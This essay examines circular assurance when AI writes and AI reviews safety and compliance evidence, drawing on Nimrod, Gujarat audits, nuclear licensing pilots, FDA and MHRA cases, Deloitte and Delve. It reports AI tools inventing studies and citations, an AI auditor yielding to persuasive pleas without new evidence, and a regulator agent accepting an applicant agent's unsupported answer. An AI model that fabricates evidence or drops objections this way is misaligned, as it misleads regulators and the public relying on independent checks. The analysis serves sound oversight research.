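# AI-Written Compliance Evidence, AI Auditors and the Risk of Circular Assurance

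## What is an independent safety check supposed to add?

Safety assurance is the work done before a machine, medicine or piece of software goes into use to show that it is acceptably safe. In most regulated industries, one party produces the evidence and another, which had no part in producing it, checks it and decides whether to accept it. The public usually sees only the final certificate, whose reliability depends largely on that check.

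Suppliers and auditors are both starting to use language models. A language model (LLM) is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. This lets it write and analyse documents and code in the style of almost any profession, whether or not the content is true. If a supplier writes its safety documents with one model and the auditor reads them with a similar one, the audit may add very little. Circular assurance, which is much older than AI, is assurance whose checks depend on the same models, documents or parties as the thing they check.

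### From hazard analysis to certificate

When a wheel locks, the controller for a car's anti-lock brakes briefly releases that wheel's brake so that the tyre can grip again. It detects locking with a speed sensor, and a broken sensor that reads zero can look just like a locked wheel. Software that acts on the reading without checking it would release a brake that the driver needs.

The paperwork starts with a hazard analysis. Safety engineers at the brake supplier list what could go wrong, how badly it could hurt people and how likely it is, then use this to set how demanding the rest of the work must be. Colleagues outside the authoring team review the analysis, and so does the car maker that will buy the controller. If the engineers thought of the broken sensor, they write a requirement for it, such as that the controller must recognise an implausible reading and fall back to ordinary braking.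 Developers then write a design and code to meet the requirement, and testers write tests and report the results. Someone also keeps a traceability matrix, a table that links each requirement to the code and tests that answer it.

The supplier's safety manager combines all of this into an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The top claim is that the brakes are acceptably safe. Beneath it are claims about each hazard, and at the bottom are the analyses and test reports. Guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence gives practical reasons for writing the argument down: written evidence carries more legal weight than spoken testimony, and staff who leave are no longer there to explain what they remember.

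The independent assessor is a person or body that judges the evidence without having produced it or answering to those who did. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) describes this job for mining machines, and most of the description also applies to brakes. The assessor traces each risk to the measure that should control it and the test that should confirm the measure works, and also chooses some tests to watch. The assessor's report lists any unsupported safety claims and ends in acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

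In practice, the assessment can be quite short. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a university text that draws mainly on the process industry, describes assessors who spot-check the main documents and interview staff, often using a checklist. One or two people typically spend a few days preparing and another day or two on the visit.

The car maker accepts the controller based on this work, and a public authority makes the final decision. In European Union (2024) law, type-approval is the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant rules. Ellims (2025) pointed out in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers, that the UN regulations on brakes also require makers to open certain safety documents to the licensing bodies. An authority does not have to accept an assessor's conclusion. The 61508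 Association (2023) warns in its guide to assessing industrial software in Britain that government safety inspectors have not committed to treating such an assessment as sufficient evidence. The audit chain is this sequence of parties, from the engineer who produces evidence to the assessor, certifier or regulator who accepts it.

### Who counts as independent

Written standards specify what each party in the chain must produce. IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, and Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, calls it probably the most widely accepted of its kind. ISO 26262 covers electronics and software in road vehicles, including the brake controller, and DO-178C covers software in aircraft. These standards require a lot of documentation. Peter Ladkin, the engineer Ellims was answering,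 counts more than 50 documentation requirements for software under one part of IEC 61508 alone.

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's opinion on the controls over security and related matters at a company that stores or processes other firms' data. Customers ask for the report before they hand over their data. The company being examined chooses and pays the accounting firm.

IEC 61508 is unusually explicit about how independent an assessor must be. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding, and Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* lists the requirements for each. An independent person may assess a SIL 1 or SIL 2 function, though an independent department is preferable at SIL 2. SIL 3 requires at least an independent department, and preferably an independent organisation. SIL 4 requires an independent organisation. Sammarco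 and Fries add that novel or complex designs can justify more independence.

According to Omron's *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*, a company's own unit can qualify as an independent "organisation" if its management and resources are separate from those of the development team, while a small firm may have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) explains that the required level of independence rises with risk because higher risk calls for stronger protection against people confirming their own beliefs, on top of protection against technical error. Intertek sells such assessments, but the reasoning seems right.

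However, each of these levels of independence describes the checker's position in an organisation, and a checker can be organisationally distant from the people whose work it reviews and still add nothing.

### Interest, information and error

It helps to ask three separate questions about any checker, and the broken wheel sensor shows why.

Independence of interest concerns who pays and employs the checker. An assessor whose next contract depends on the brake supplier's goodwill has a reason not to ask awkward questions about sensors. Even an honest assessor can easily find a client's explanation convincing when the alternative is losing the client.

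Independence of information concerns whether the checker sees anything besides the author's documents. Suppose the engineers never considered that a sensor might break. The hazard analysis omits this failure, so the requirements and tests omit it too, and the traceability matrix shows no gaps. An assessor who reads only these documents will find them consistent, but unplugging a sensor on a test car will quickly reveal the fault.

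Independence of error means that the checker fails on different items from the author. An honest assessor with a test car may still never think of unplugging the sensor, perhaps because the assessor and the author trained on the same textbooks and work from the same checklist. Their errors are then correlated, meaning they tend to occur on the same items, so the assessor catches fewer of the author's misses than a reader would expect from two separate signatures.

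A check becomes circular when it lacks independence of interest, information or error. Involving the same parties in the work and the check compromises independence of interest, and relying on the same documents compromises independence of information. Using the same AI models threatens independence of error. AI makes this last problem new, although people have long shared blind spots too.

### The Nimrod safety case

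On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Design flaws dating from between 1969 and 1989 had allowed fuel to reach a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team completed it, and QinetiQ, a separate company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. On paper, this organisational separation is about as much independence as IEC 61508 ever requires.

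Haddon-Cave's report into the loss of XV230 found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave's later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), adds that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon, and that few of the crews and engineers who worked with the Nimrod knew the safety case existed.

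The adviser had no independence of information because it did not look. Haddon-Cave's diagnosis also points to correlated errors. The three organisations had separate managers, but people in all of them wrongly assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and so the safety case became a "tickbox" exercise for everyone involved. Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case drawn up with proper care would have prevented the loss.

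In the speech, Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults of military safety cases generally, not just Nimrod's. Consultants wrote them at great length, partly to justify the invoice and partly for the "thud factor" of a heavy document, and auditors tended to examine the process rather than the substance. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard a similar complaint about the railways from one former inspector, who said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

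Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable". He wanted to keep them but make them shorter, and to give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major part in writing them. The ministry also gained an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority. Defence Equipment and Support, a body within the ministry, counts the regulator among the Review's most significant results.

### The Gujarat auditors

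Disaster inquiries start from a check that failed, so they cannot show how often checks fail. The best evidence on how often they fail comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required its dirtier plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules barred an auditor from serving the same plant for more than three years running and let the regulator revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. But the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were presumably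 not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Teams from engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements.

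Under the old rules, the audits were close to useless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, and plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the scheme.

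The reforms were introduced together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Some false reporting also continued after them. Duflo and colleagues caution that results may differ in other industries and countries, and I would not expect the 29% figure to hold for brake controllers.

The mechanism applies in other settings too. The new rules changed whom the auditor had to please and added a source of information that the plant did not control. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers beforehand that the audits were unreliable, but nobody could have quantified the problem without the repeat measurements.

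### Why cheap, fluent text matters

None of these failures needed a language model. What a language model changes is the cost of a convincing document.

Audit chains use documents as evidence, and those documents were valuable partly because they took effort to write. It was hard to write a detailed and consistent hazard analysis of a brake controller without thinking about how brakes fail. A detailed document never guaranteed careful thinking, as the Nimrod consultants showed, but a careless team often left traces such as contradictory terms, missing references or a requirement with no test. An assessor with a few days and a checklist could find those traces. A language model can remove them without anyone having thought through the hazards.

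Antony, an engineer at a company that sells traceability software, makes a related point in *Compliance Was Never About the Document*. Compliance documents that took weeks to write now take hours, and inconsistencies become hard to find among so many documents. A traceability link added the day before an audit looks identical to one that dates from the design work. Antony argues that if an AI reviewer, meaning a language model used to judge evidence, checks documents that another model wrote, it establishes only that the documents agree with each other. As in the broken sensor example, the brake can still fail to hold even though every document matches.

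A small experiment in Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* suggests that an AI auditor can lean towards the party it audits, even when it has no career to protect and nobody is paying it. The experiment used 150 artificial, borderline cases in which one AI system defended a decision without quite enough evidence and another audited it. When the defending system could not reply, the auditor wrongly passed none of 25 cases. When it could reply, the auditor dropped its objection in about 12% of cases after a well-put explanation that added no new evidence. Reminding the auditor to stay independent cut this to 4%.

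AI can speed up the reading of compliance documents as well as the writing, which is a real argument for AI review. A model can go through every document, where a human assessor samples a few. The Nimrod reports recorded many hazards as "Open", and a reviewer that read them to the end could have raised the alarm before the sign-off. Reading the reports would not have been enough in Gujarat. A model with all the audit reports might well have noticed the suspicious cluster of readings just under the limit, but the cluster had possible innocent explanations, such as plants cleaning up just enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues had to send someone back to measure emissions at the chimney to rule those out.

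## Where does AI already write the evidence, and where does it already review it?

The best public evidence about AI in the audit chain comes from nuclear licensing in the United States. National laboratories there have tested using language models to write safety documents, and staff at the regulator use one to help them read applications. Most of these uses are still trials on selected material, although announcements can make them sound routine.

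### Drafting nuclear safety documents

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from Everstar, had turned a reactor safety analysis into a 208-page draft of part of a licence application. The tool took one day to do a task that, according to the department, typically takes a team of people four to six weeks.

Gordian took a safety analysis that experts had already written and recast it as a licence application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. The experts had written the analysis for the Department of Energy, which authorises demonstration reactors, and it covered a generic gas-cooled reactor that nobody was applying to build. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) adds that the draft covered one chapter and that the test used only open documents. Experts also wrote step-by-step instructions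 for the tool, including a rule that it must cite its sources.

The expert who reviewed the draft judged it consistent with a "Revision 0 document", a first issue that will go through more revisions. Gordian also listed information missing from its source documents. However, it had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Operators keep a coolant temperature, for example, within a normal range well away from the limit at which damage could begin, so a document that confuses the two misstates the safety margin.

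The one-day figure covers generating the draft. The department does not say how long the expert took to check it, so the time saved on a finished chapter is unknown.

A month earlier, Idaho National Laboratory had reported a similar test. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used a pre-release Microsoft tool to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a reactor test facility, which they assumed would host a hypothetical reactor. Expert reviewers found the chapter an acceptable technical first draft, and the team expects such tools to cut the work of writing these documents by about 50%. The team could use only OpenAI's gpt-4o on the secure government cloud, an old model due for retirement the following month, so newer models may well do better.

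The Microsoft tool uses several AI agents, including one that writes text and another that reviews it. In the Idaho test, all of them ran on gpt-4o, so the same model wrote and reviewed the safety document before any human expert assessed it. This internal review is a sensible way to tidy up a draft, but it should not count as an independent check. The Department of Energy plans a similar step for Gordian, in which a "reviewing agent" will compare AI-generated documents with NRC guidance before submission.

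Real applications may follow soon. Lacich's *AI For Permitting*, a joint Microsoft and Idaho presentation to the NRC, lists pilot projects including the licence renewal of a university reactor and the licensing of a commercial microreactor. Microsoft estimates that its tool could cut the cost of compiling permitting documents by 25% to 75%, and also advertises it to regulators as a way to find problems faster. The agendas of the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list other industry projects, such as Duke Energy's work on renewing plant licences.

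AI has spread further in running existing nuclear plants. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reports that nearly all 94 US reactors were offered AI for their operations during 2026 and that most accepted. That figure is of little help in judging who writes the reactors' licensing evidence.

### AI inside the nuclear regulator

The NRC's main AI tool is SimplifAI, a chatbot that answers staff questions from the agency's own documents. It launched in August 2025 and runs on an OpenAI model, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC's *How We Are Using AI* lists it as deployed and says that AI does not replace professional judgment. SimplifAI is a general tool, and some of its uses are better established than others. In March 2026, Basia Sall, the agency's chief data officer, told FedScoop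 that most of the NRC's AI uses were still pilots.

*Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, a September 2025 presentation by NRC branch chief Nakanishi, gives the clearest description of how SimplifAI helps with a safety review. A power uprate is permission to run an existing reactor at higher power. The review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency. SimplifAI can check whether an application contains the required elements, which is largely clerical. NRC staff were also testing it on more technical work, such as comparing current applications with earlier approvals and with the agency's past questions.

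A more consequential sample prompt in the presentation has SimplifAI sort the technical sections of an application into three bins and explain each choice. The sorting follows the NRC's "graded approach", which matches review effort to what each section needs. If the AI puts a section in the wrong bin and nobody notices, the human reviewer may give that section too little attention. So an AI tool can affect a safety review without writing any of its conclusions. Nakanishi says, however, that the tool must always remain an assistant, with a human in the loop.

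The NRC wants to use AI more widely in its reviews. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* lists licence renewals and reviews of advanced reactors among the uses under way or in development. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) sets out plans for 2026 to pilot AI agents and to use AI in deciding whether applications are complete enough to accept. By November 2026, the NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a page named after the administration's new term for AI, listed the review of complex licence applications among the work AI was strengthening.

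It is hard to tell how much time this saves. *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that Sall said in June that AI was shortening reviews. But the NRC made several other changes over the same period. Its March 2026 conference poster, *Efficiency in Action*, lists AI alongside tighter scheduling, closer performance monitoring and the graded approach. Without AI, the agency had already cut staff hours by 35% and schedules by 40% for some reactor licensing work. To attribute the saved months to AI, one would have to compare these reviews with similar ones done without it.

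OpenAI models have drafted a reactor safety document in Idaho and now help NRC staff to read applications. This shows that nothing about the available tools would prevent the same model family from working on both sides of a real NRC application. It does not show that this has happened, because the Idaho document was a test under the Department of Energy's process. The NRC may also have been involved in the Gordian test. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* names it as a collaborator, but the department's announcement does not.

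### A proposal to let the two sides' agents talk

Researchers at Argonne and Idaho National Laboratories propose a system in which the applicant's AI agents answer questions from the regulator's AI agents (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols*). The NRC now sends formal questions, called requests for additional information, and a single round typically takes 60 to 90 days. Under the proposal, the agents would settle routine questions themselves and record every message in a permanent log. A human would still have to sign anything legally binding, including a formal question or a final safety evaluation.

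The proposal comes with two striking figures, and both need some unpacking.

Dave and colleagues found that 95% of exchanges had no "blocking issues". They had a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, classify 1,236 documents from the NRC's files on advanced reactors. A document counted as blocked if it was waiting for something outside the exchange, such as guidance from the NRC or data from a vendor. The 95% figure therefore does not measure how many questions an AI could safely answer. The researchers rate only 12% of questions as routine and 57% as complex, and each complex question takes an average of 120 hours of human work.

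The other figure is a 65% time saving, from 42 months to 15. It comes from a model of a review with 4,000 questions, in which the slowest group is the 291 questions about novel technology. The calculation for that group runs as follows:

- Most of the questions (252) can proceed in parallel. Dave and colleagues allow 15 days for technical computation, 84 days for human experts to review the answers at three a day, and 5 days for routing, which makes 104 days.
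- The rest depend on earlier answers, in chains of six. Each step takes 15 days of computation, 7 of human review and 5 of routing, so a chain takes 6 × 27 = 162 days.
- Together these come to 266 days, or about 9 months. Adding a fixed 6 months of work before the application gives 15 months.

Nobody has measured these times on a real AI-to-AI review. The five-day routing time in particular is an assumption about a system that so far exists only as a demonstration. If each side uses AI internally but people still handle the formal correspondence, the model puts the process at 21 months. In the model, then, using AI separately on each side accounts for 21 of the 27 months saved, and connecting the agents saves only six more.

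The projected fall in cost, from $89 million to between $21 million and $44 million, rests on the authors' own estimates of how much labour AI could replace. In their middle scenario, AI replaces 72% of the work on complex questions. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation of the same work, compares the middle result of $28 million and 15 months with $500 million and seven years for an earlier reactor design by NuScale. That comparison makes the saving look much larger than the paper's own baseline of $89 million does.

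Dave and colleagues built a working demonstration, a mock review of fault-detection software. In one exchange, the regulator's agent asked about false alarms and missed faults. The applicant's agent replied with test results and mentioned that a validation report was available. The exchange closed as resolved in under two minutes, without the regulator's agent asking for the report. In another, the applicant's agent said that its test reports had not had an independent quality review, and the regulator's agent drafted a formal question for a human to approve.

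The second exchange is encouraging, but it depended on the applicant's agent volunteering the problem. In the first, the regulator's agent had only the applicant's word, like an assessor who reads the brake supplier's documents but never unplugs the sensor. The permanent log would let someone discover this later, but it would not make the answer true. Dave and colleagues warn that "a signed hallucination is a permanent hallucination" and propose requiring a chain of citations behind every binding statement.

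### Why agencies want it, and the case against

Applicants and the NRC both have reasons to adopt these tools. NuScale spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour on its design certification, during which the NRC asked over 4,000 questions. The NRC took an average of 148 days to hire someone in the 2023 financial year, so it cannot quickly add reviewers. It also hopes that SimplifAI will preserve some of what departing staff know. In May 2025, Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its reviews. With slow hiring and fixed deadlines, the NRC will probably use any tool that lets its staff read faster.

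Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to much of this in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that is often critical of the AI industry. They argue that the purpose of licensing is to reason about a plant's safety, explore the trade-offs in its design and explain why it is safe. Generating the documents faster does not achieve this, and a very small mistake in them could have cascading consequences. They also warn that giving AI models access to sensitive nuclear data could help weapons spread, and that AI companies now invest in the nuclear suppliers they hope to buy power from.

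They called the claims of faster and cheaper licensing unsubstantiated. The report appeared in November 2025, before the Idaho and Gordian results, and there is now some evidence that AI speeds up a first draft. The argument about reasoning is stronger, but it applies less to Gordian's draft, because human experts had already done the reasoning and reformatting their work is a fairly good use for a language model. It applies more when a model writes the original hazard analysis and the engineers skip the thinking behind it. Gordian also mixed up limits and ranges, which shows that even a conversion can introduce small but important errors.

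### Medicines

Drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) use language models more routinely than the nuclear sector does. Novo Nordisk drafts clinical study reports, the detailed accounts of trials that companies submit to regulators, with a tool built on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic, the supplier, says drafting time fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Like the figure for Gordian, this excludes the time spent checking the drafts.

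The FDA launched an AI assistant, Elsa, for all staff in June 2025. The agency said employees were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to choose which sites to inspect, and that it could summarise reports of side effects. Dave and colleagues note that nearly 2,000 drug factories, 42% of those registered, were overdue for FDA safety checks in 2024.

In July 2025 CNN reported that, according to FDA employees, Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real research. Some employees found it useful for meeting notes and summaries, but said it could not help much with reviews because it lacked access to many relevant documents, including company submissions. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could hallucinate. Commissioner Marty Makary said he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff did not have to use Elsa.

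The agency expanded its use of AI anyway. In December 2025 it said that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa voluntarily, and it offered all employees optional AI agents for tasks that included reviewing products before approval and validating reviews. Elsa has since reached version 4.0. The 70% figure shows that the tool is popular, but it may count someone who used Elsa once to edit an email the same as someone who relied on it to assess a trial.

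### Vehicles, aircraft, security reports and audits

Road vehicles and avionics are harder to assess because suppliers, manufacturers and authorities exchange most of their safety evidence in private. The car industry at least has published research. *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Nouri et al., 2024) presents a prototype that drafts hazard analyses and safety requirements. A prototype is weak evidence of what a brake supplier does on an ordinary project, and there is no comparable basis for an adoption figure in avionics.

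Companies preparing for SOC 2 security reports can already buy AI that both writes and checks compliance evidence. Vanta, which sells compliance software, launched an AI agent in 2025 that drafts a client's security policies and looks for gaps in the client's evidence. Both functions serve the company being examined, so the accounting firm still has to do its own check.

Financial audit has better survey data. KPMG, which sells both audits and AI advice, reported in 2024 that 72% of the companies it surveyed were using or piloting some form of AI in financial reporting. The US audit regulator found in 2024 that audit firms used generative AI mainly for administration and research. Britain's Financial Reporting Council found in 2025 that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how their automated tools, including AI, affected audit quality. These firms had therefore started using the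 tools without a good way to tell whether they helped auditors catch more errors or fewer.

In the table, "not established" means that public evidence does not settle the question either way.

| Sector | AI as author | AI as reviewer | Both documented on the same file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Piloted: Gordian and the Idaho test | Deployed as a staff assistant; technical review piloted; agent-to-agent review proposed | Only in tests: one tool drafted and reviewed the Idaho chapter, and a mock review had AI on both sides |
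| Medicines | Deployed for clinical study reports | Deployed: Elsa, with optional AI agents | Not established |
| Avionics | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Road vehicles | Research prototypes | Not established | Not established |
| Software security reports | Deployed in compliance software | Deployed for the company's own checks; use by auditors not established | Not established |
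| Financial audit | Deployed or piloted in financial reporting | Deployed, mainly for administration and research | Not established |

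## What has gone wrong so far, and what exposed it?

In the failures made public so far, organisations used AI or ready-made text to produce compliance documents, and the people who should have checked them apparently did not do so properly. These failures are simpler than one AI system approving another's work. Four cases are public in enough detail to compare, although the facts of one are still disputed.

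### Drug records that nobody reviewed

Purolea Cosmetics Lab made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled as relief for shingles and genital herpes. When FDA investigators inspected the plant in October 2025, the owner told them she had used AI agents to write the company's drug specifications, procedures and master production records. A specification lists what a drug must contain and which tests it must pass, and a master production record sets out the recipe and steps for every batch. A company that keeps such documents is in effect claiming it knows how to make the same safe product each time.

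US regulations require the manufacturer's own quality unit to check these documents and approve or reject them. ISPE, a professional body for pharmaceutical engineers, says that Purolea's quality unit did not verify the AI's output before the company used it in manufacturing. The FDA cited this in its warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), as a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), which sets out the quality unit's duty. The law firm DLA Piper, in *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), says this is the first time the FDA has cited a drug maker for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing obligations.

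Investigators told Purolea's owner that the company had distributed its drugs without process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification requires. She replied that she had not known the law required it, because her AI agent had never told her.

The public record does not include what the owner asked the agent, so the model may not have written anything false. A model asked for a specification will usually write one, and may not mention that the company must also validate its process. But the owner was apparently using the same tool to write her documents and to find out which documents she needed. Anything the tool left out was then missing both from the paperwork and from her idea of what it should contain. Someone trained in drug manufacturing would have known to ask about validation, even if every document on file looked perfect.

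The investigators discovered the extent of the problems only by visiting the plant, where they found insects, filth and leaves in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing space directly to the outdoors. Purolea had released finished products without testing them for harmful microbes and had accepted its suppliers' certificates for ingredients without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. Some of those ingredients were at risk of a type of contamination that has caused fatal poisonings elsewhere, although the FDA did not report finding it in Purolea's products.

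Purolea skipped basic tests and would probably have failed this inspection with handwritten records too. The insects were also unrelated to its use of AI. Besides neglecting to check the AI's work, its quality unit failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. AI produced official-looking documents for a company that did not know the rules. Purolea has stopped making drugs, but some of its unexpired products were still in distribution when the FDA wrote to it.

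### Replies to inspectors that cited imaginary guidance

British inspectors have encountered AI-written documents at a later stage, after an inspection has found problems. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) inspects companies that make and test medicines. A company with serious deficiencies must write back to explain what caused them and how it will fix them. In its response, the company claims to have understood the problem, and the agency relies on that response when deciding what to do next.

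Some of these responses cited MHRA guidance that does not exist, according to the MHRA's *Use of AI for GXP inspection responses* (2026). Others cited inappropriate regulations or seemed designed to mislead. One response ran to more than 90 pages without addressing the deficiencies the inspectors had found.

Technical staff at each company should have reviewed the response, and someone with authority should have signed it off. The MHRA does not say whether these people missed the errors or never checked the response. It treats such errors as signs of a weak quality system, whether or not AI caused them, and may reject the response or give the company higher priority for future inspections.

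The agency's own staff found the invented references, since they were well placed to know what guidance the agency had issued. Even so, checking one AI-written response, which concerned a serious deficiency that affected patient safety, took a team from several disciplines and a full analysis of the agency's past guidance. The time needed to review and answer it rose from around 4 hours to more than 20. Its errors also delayed the correction of serious compliance failures. This is the clearest evidence among these cases that bad AI-written text can affect safety even when the regulator catches it.

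The MHRA does not say how many such responses there were or how it established that AI had written them. It says that AI can help companies explain complex technical issues and draft routine text, but it objects to unverified submissions. It invites companies to disclose their use of AI but does not require it.

A regulator that receives 90-page responses has an obvious reason to use AI to read them. This could work well for detecting invented guidance, because software can compare each citation with a complete list of the agency's publications. A language model that doesn't check such a list would be a much worse choice, since FDA staff have said that the agency's assistant, Elsa, has invented studies.

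### A consultancy's invented references

Deloitte Australia made a similar mistake in a document meant to provide assurance. The Australian government paid the firm A$440,000 for an independent review of the system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic works that do not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

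Deloitte's reviewers should have caught these errors, and the department that commissioned the report had another chance before putting it online. Neither seems to have looked up the references. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field.

Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to refund part of the fee. When the Associated Press covered the case in October 2025, the firm had not said whether AI produced the errors, though their pattern strongly suggests it did. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. This is only partly reassuring, because if the recommendations did not depend on those references, the references had made the report look better supported than it was.

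### Delve and the near-identical security reports

The largest and most disputed case involves Delve, an American startup founded in 2023 that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 security reports and similar certificates. It says it has had more than 1,700 customers. When Delve raised $32 million in 2025, its lead investor, Insight Partners, promoted it as a company that uses AI agents to do compliance work (*Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance*).

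In a SOC 2 report, the company being examined describes its systems and security measures. An accounting firm decides how to test them and reports the results and its opinion. Customers assume that the firm did this work itself.

In December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's clients to say that a spreadsheet linking to their confidential audit reports had been publicly accessible. Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, confirmed the leak a few days later and assured clients that their audit reports were still valid. In his email to them, he described the leaked reports as drafts.

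In March 2026, an anonymous employee of one client, writing as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, published allegations based on the leaked files, which they had analysed with people from other client companies. The files included 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 493 contained the same sentence about security software on staff devices. Nearly all the reports shared the same grammatical mistakes. Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and final verdict before the client had supplied a description of its business. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote these conclusions and that obliging audit firms simply signed them.

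Delve denies this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It says it gives clients a draft to edit, and licensed auditors then test the security measures independently and issue the final report. Clients can choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. It adds that shared wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard measures and the auditors supply the templates.

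This is a good answer to some of the evidence. Two companies that scan their laptops for viruses could reasonably describe the scans in the same words, so the 493 matching sentences prove little.

The matching test results are harder to explain. The leak included 259 "Type II" reports, for which the auditor must check that security measures worked over a period, here about three months. DeepDelver found that all 259 gave the same reason for not testing whether the company deletes a departing customer's data, namely that no customer had left. If each company independently had only a 5% chance of losing a customer in three months, the probability that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.95 to the power of 259, or roughly 1 in 590,000. All 259 reports also answered a question about whether the company had cyber insurance by stating that there had been no cyber incidents.

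So this text very likely came from a template, not from 259 separate examinations. Even with careless drafts, the final reports could be sound if the auditors carried out real tests and replaced the template's results with their own, but if they signed the drafts unchanged, the reports were worthless as independent checks. Comparing the final reports with the drafts and the auditors' working papers would show which happened for any given client.

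Delve's position has shifted somewhat since its first denial. In a later statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologised to customers and said that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits and halting "any automation that interacts with audit workflows". But he also called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and blamed the leak on a targeted cyberattack.

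According to Infinity Compliance, Delve said on 3 April 2026 that its internal investigation had found evidence of a breach by someone posing as a customer. The next day it confirmed that it had parted ways with Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed it. An investigation into how the files got out cannot show whether the auditors did their tests, and the fraud allegations remained unproven at that point. Development Corporate, a business blog, describes further leaked material, including an internal tool named "Selin's Report Generator" after Delve's co-founder. It also reports that Accorp, one of the two audit firms that DeepDelver says handled almost all the recent audits, has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

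The free repeat audits could provide much better evidence, as the repeat measurements did in Gujarat. If new auditors whom Delve neither chose nor paid examined the same companies, the share of original conclusions they overturned would show how reliable the first audits were.

### How much of the Delve case is about AI?

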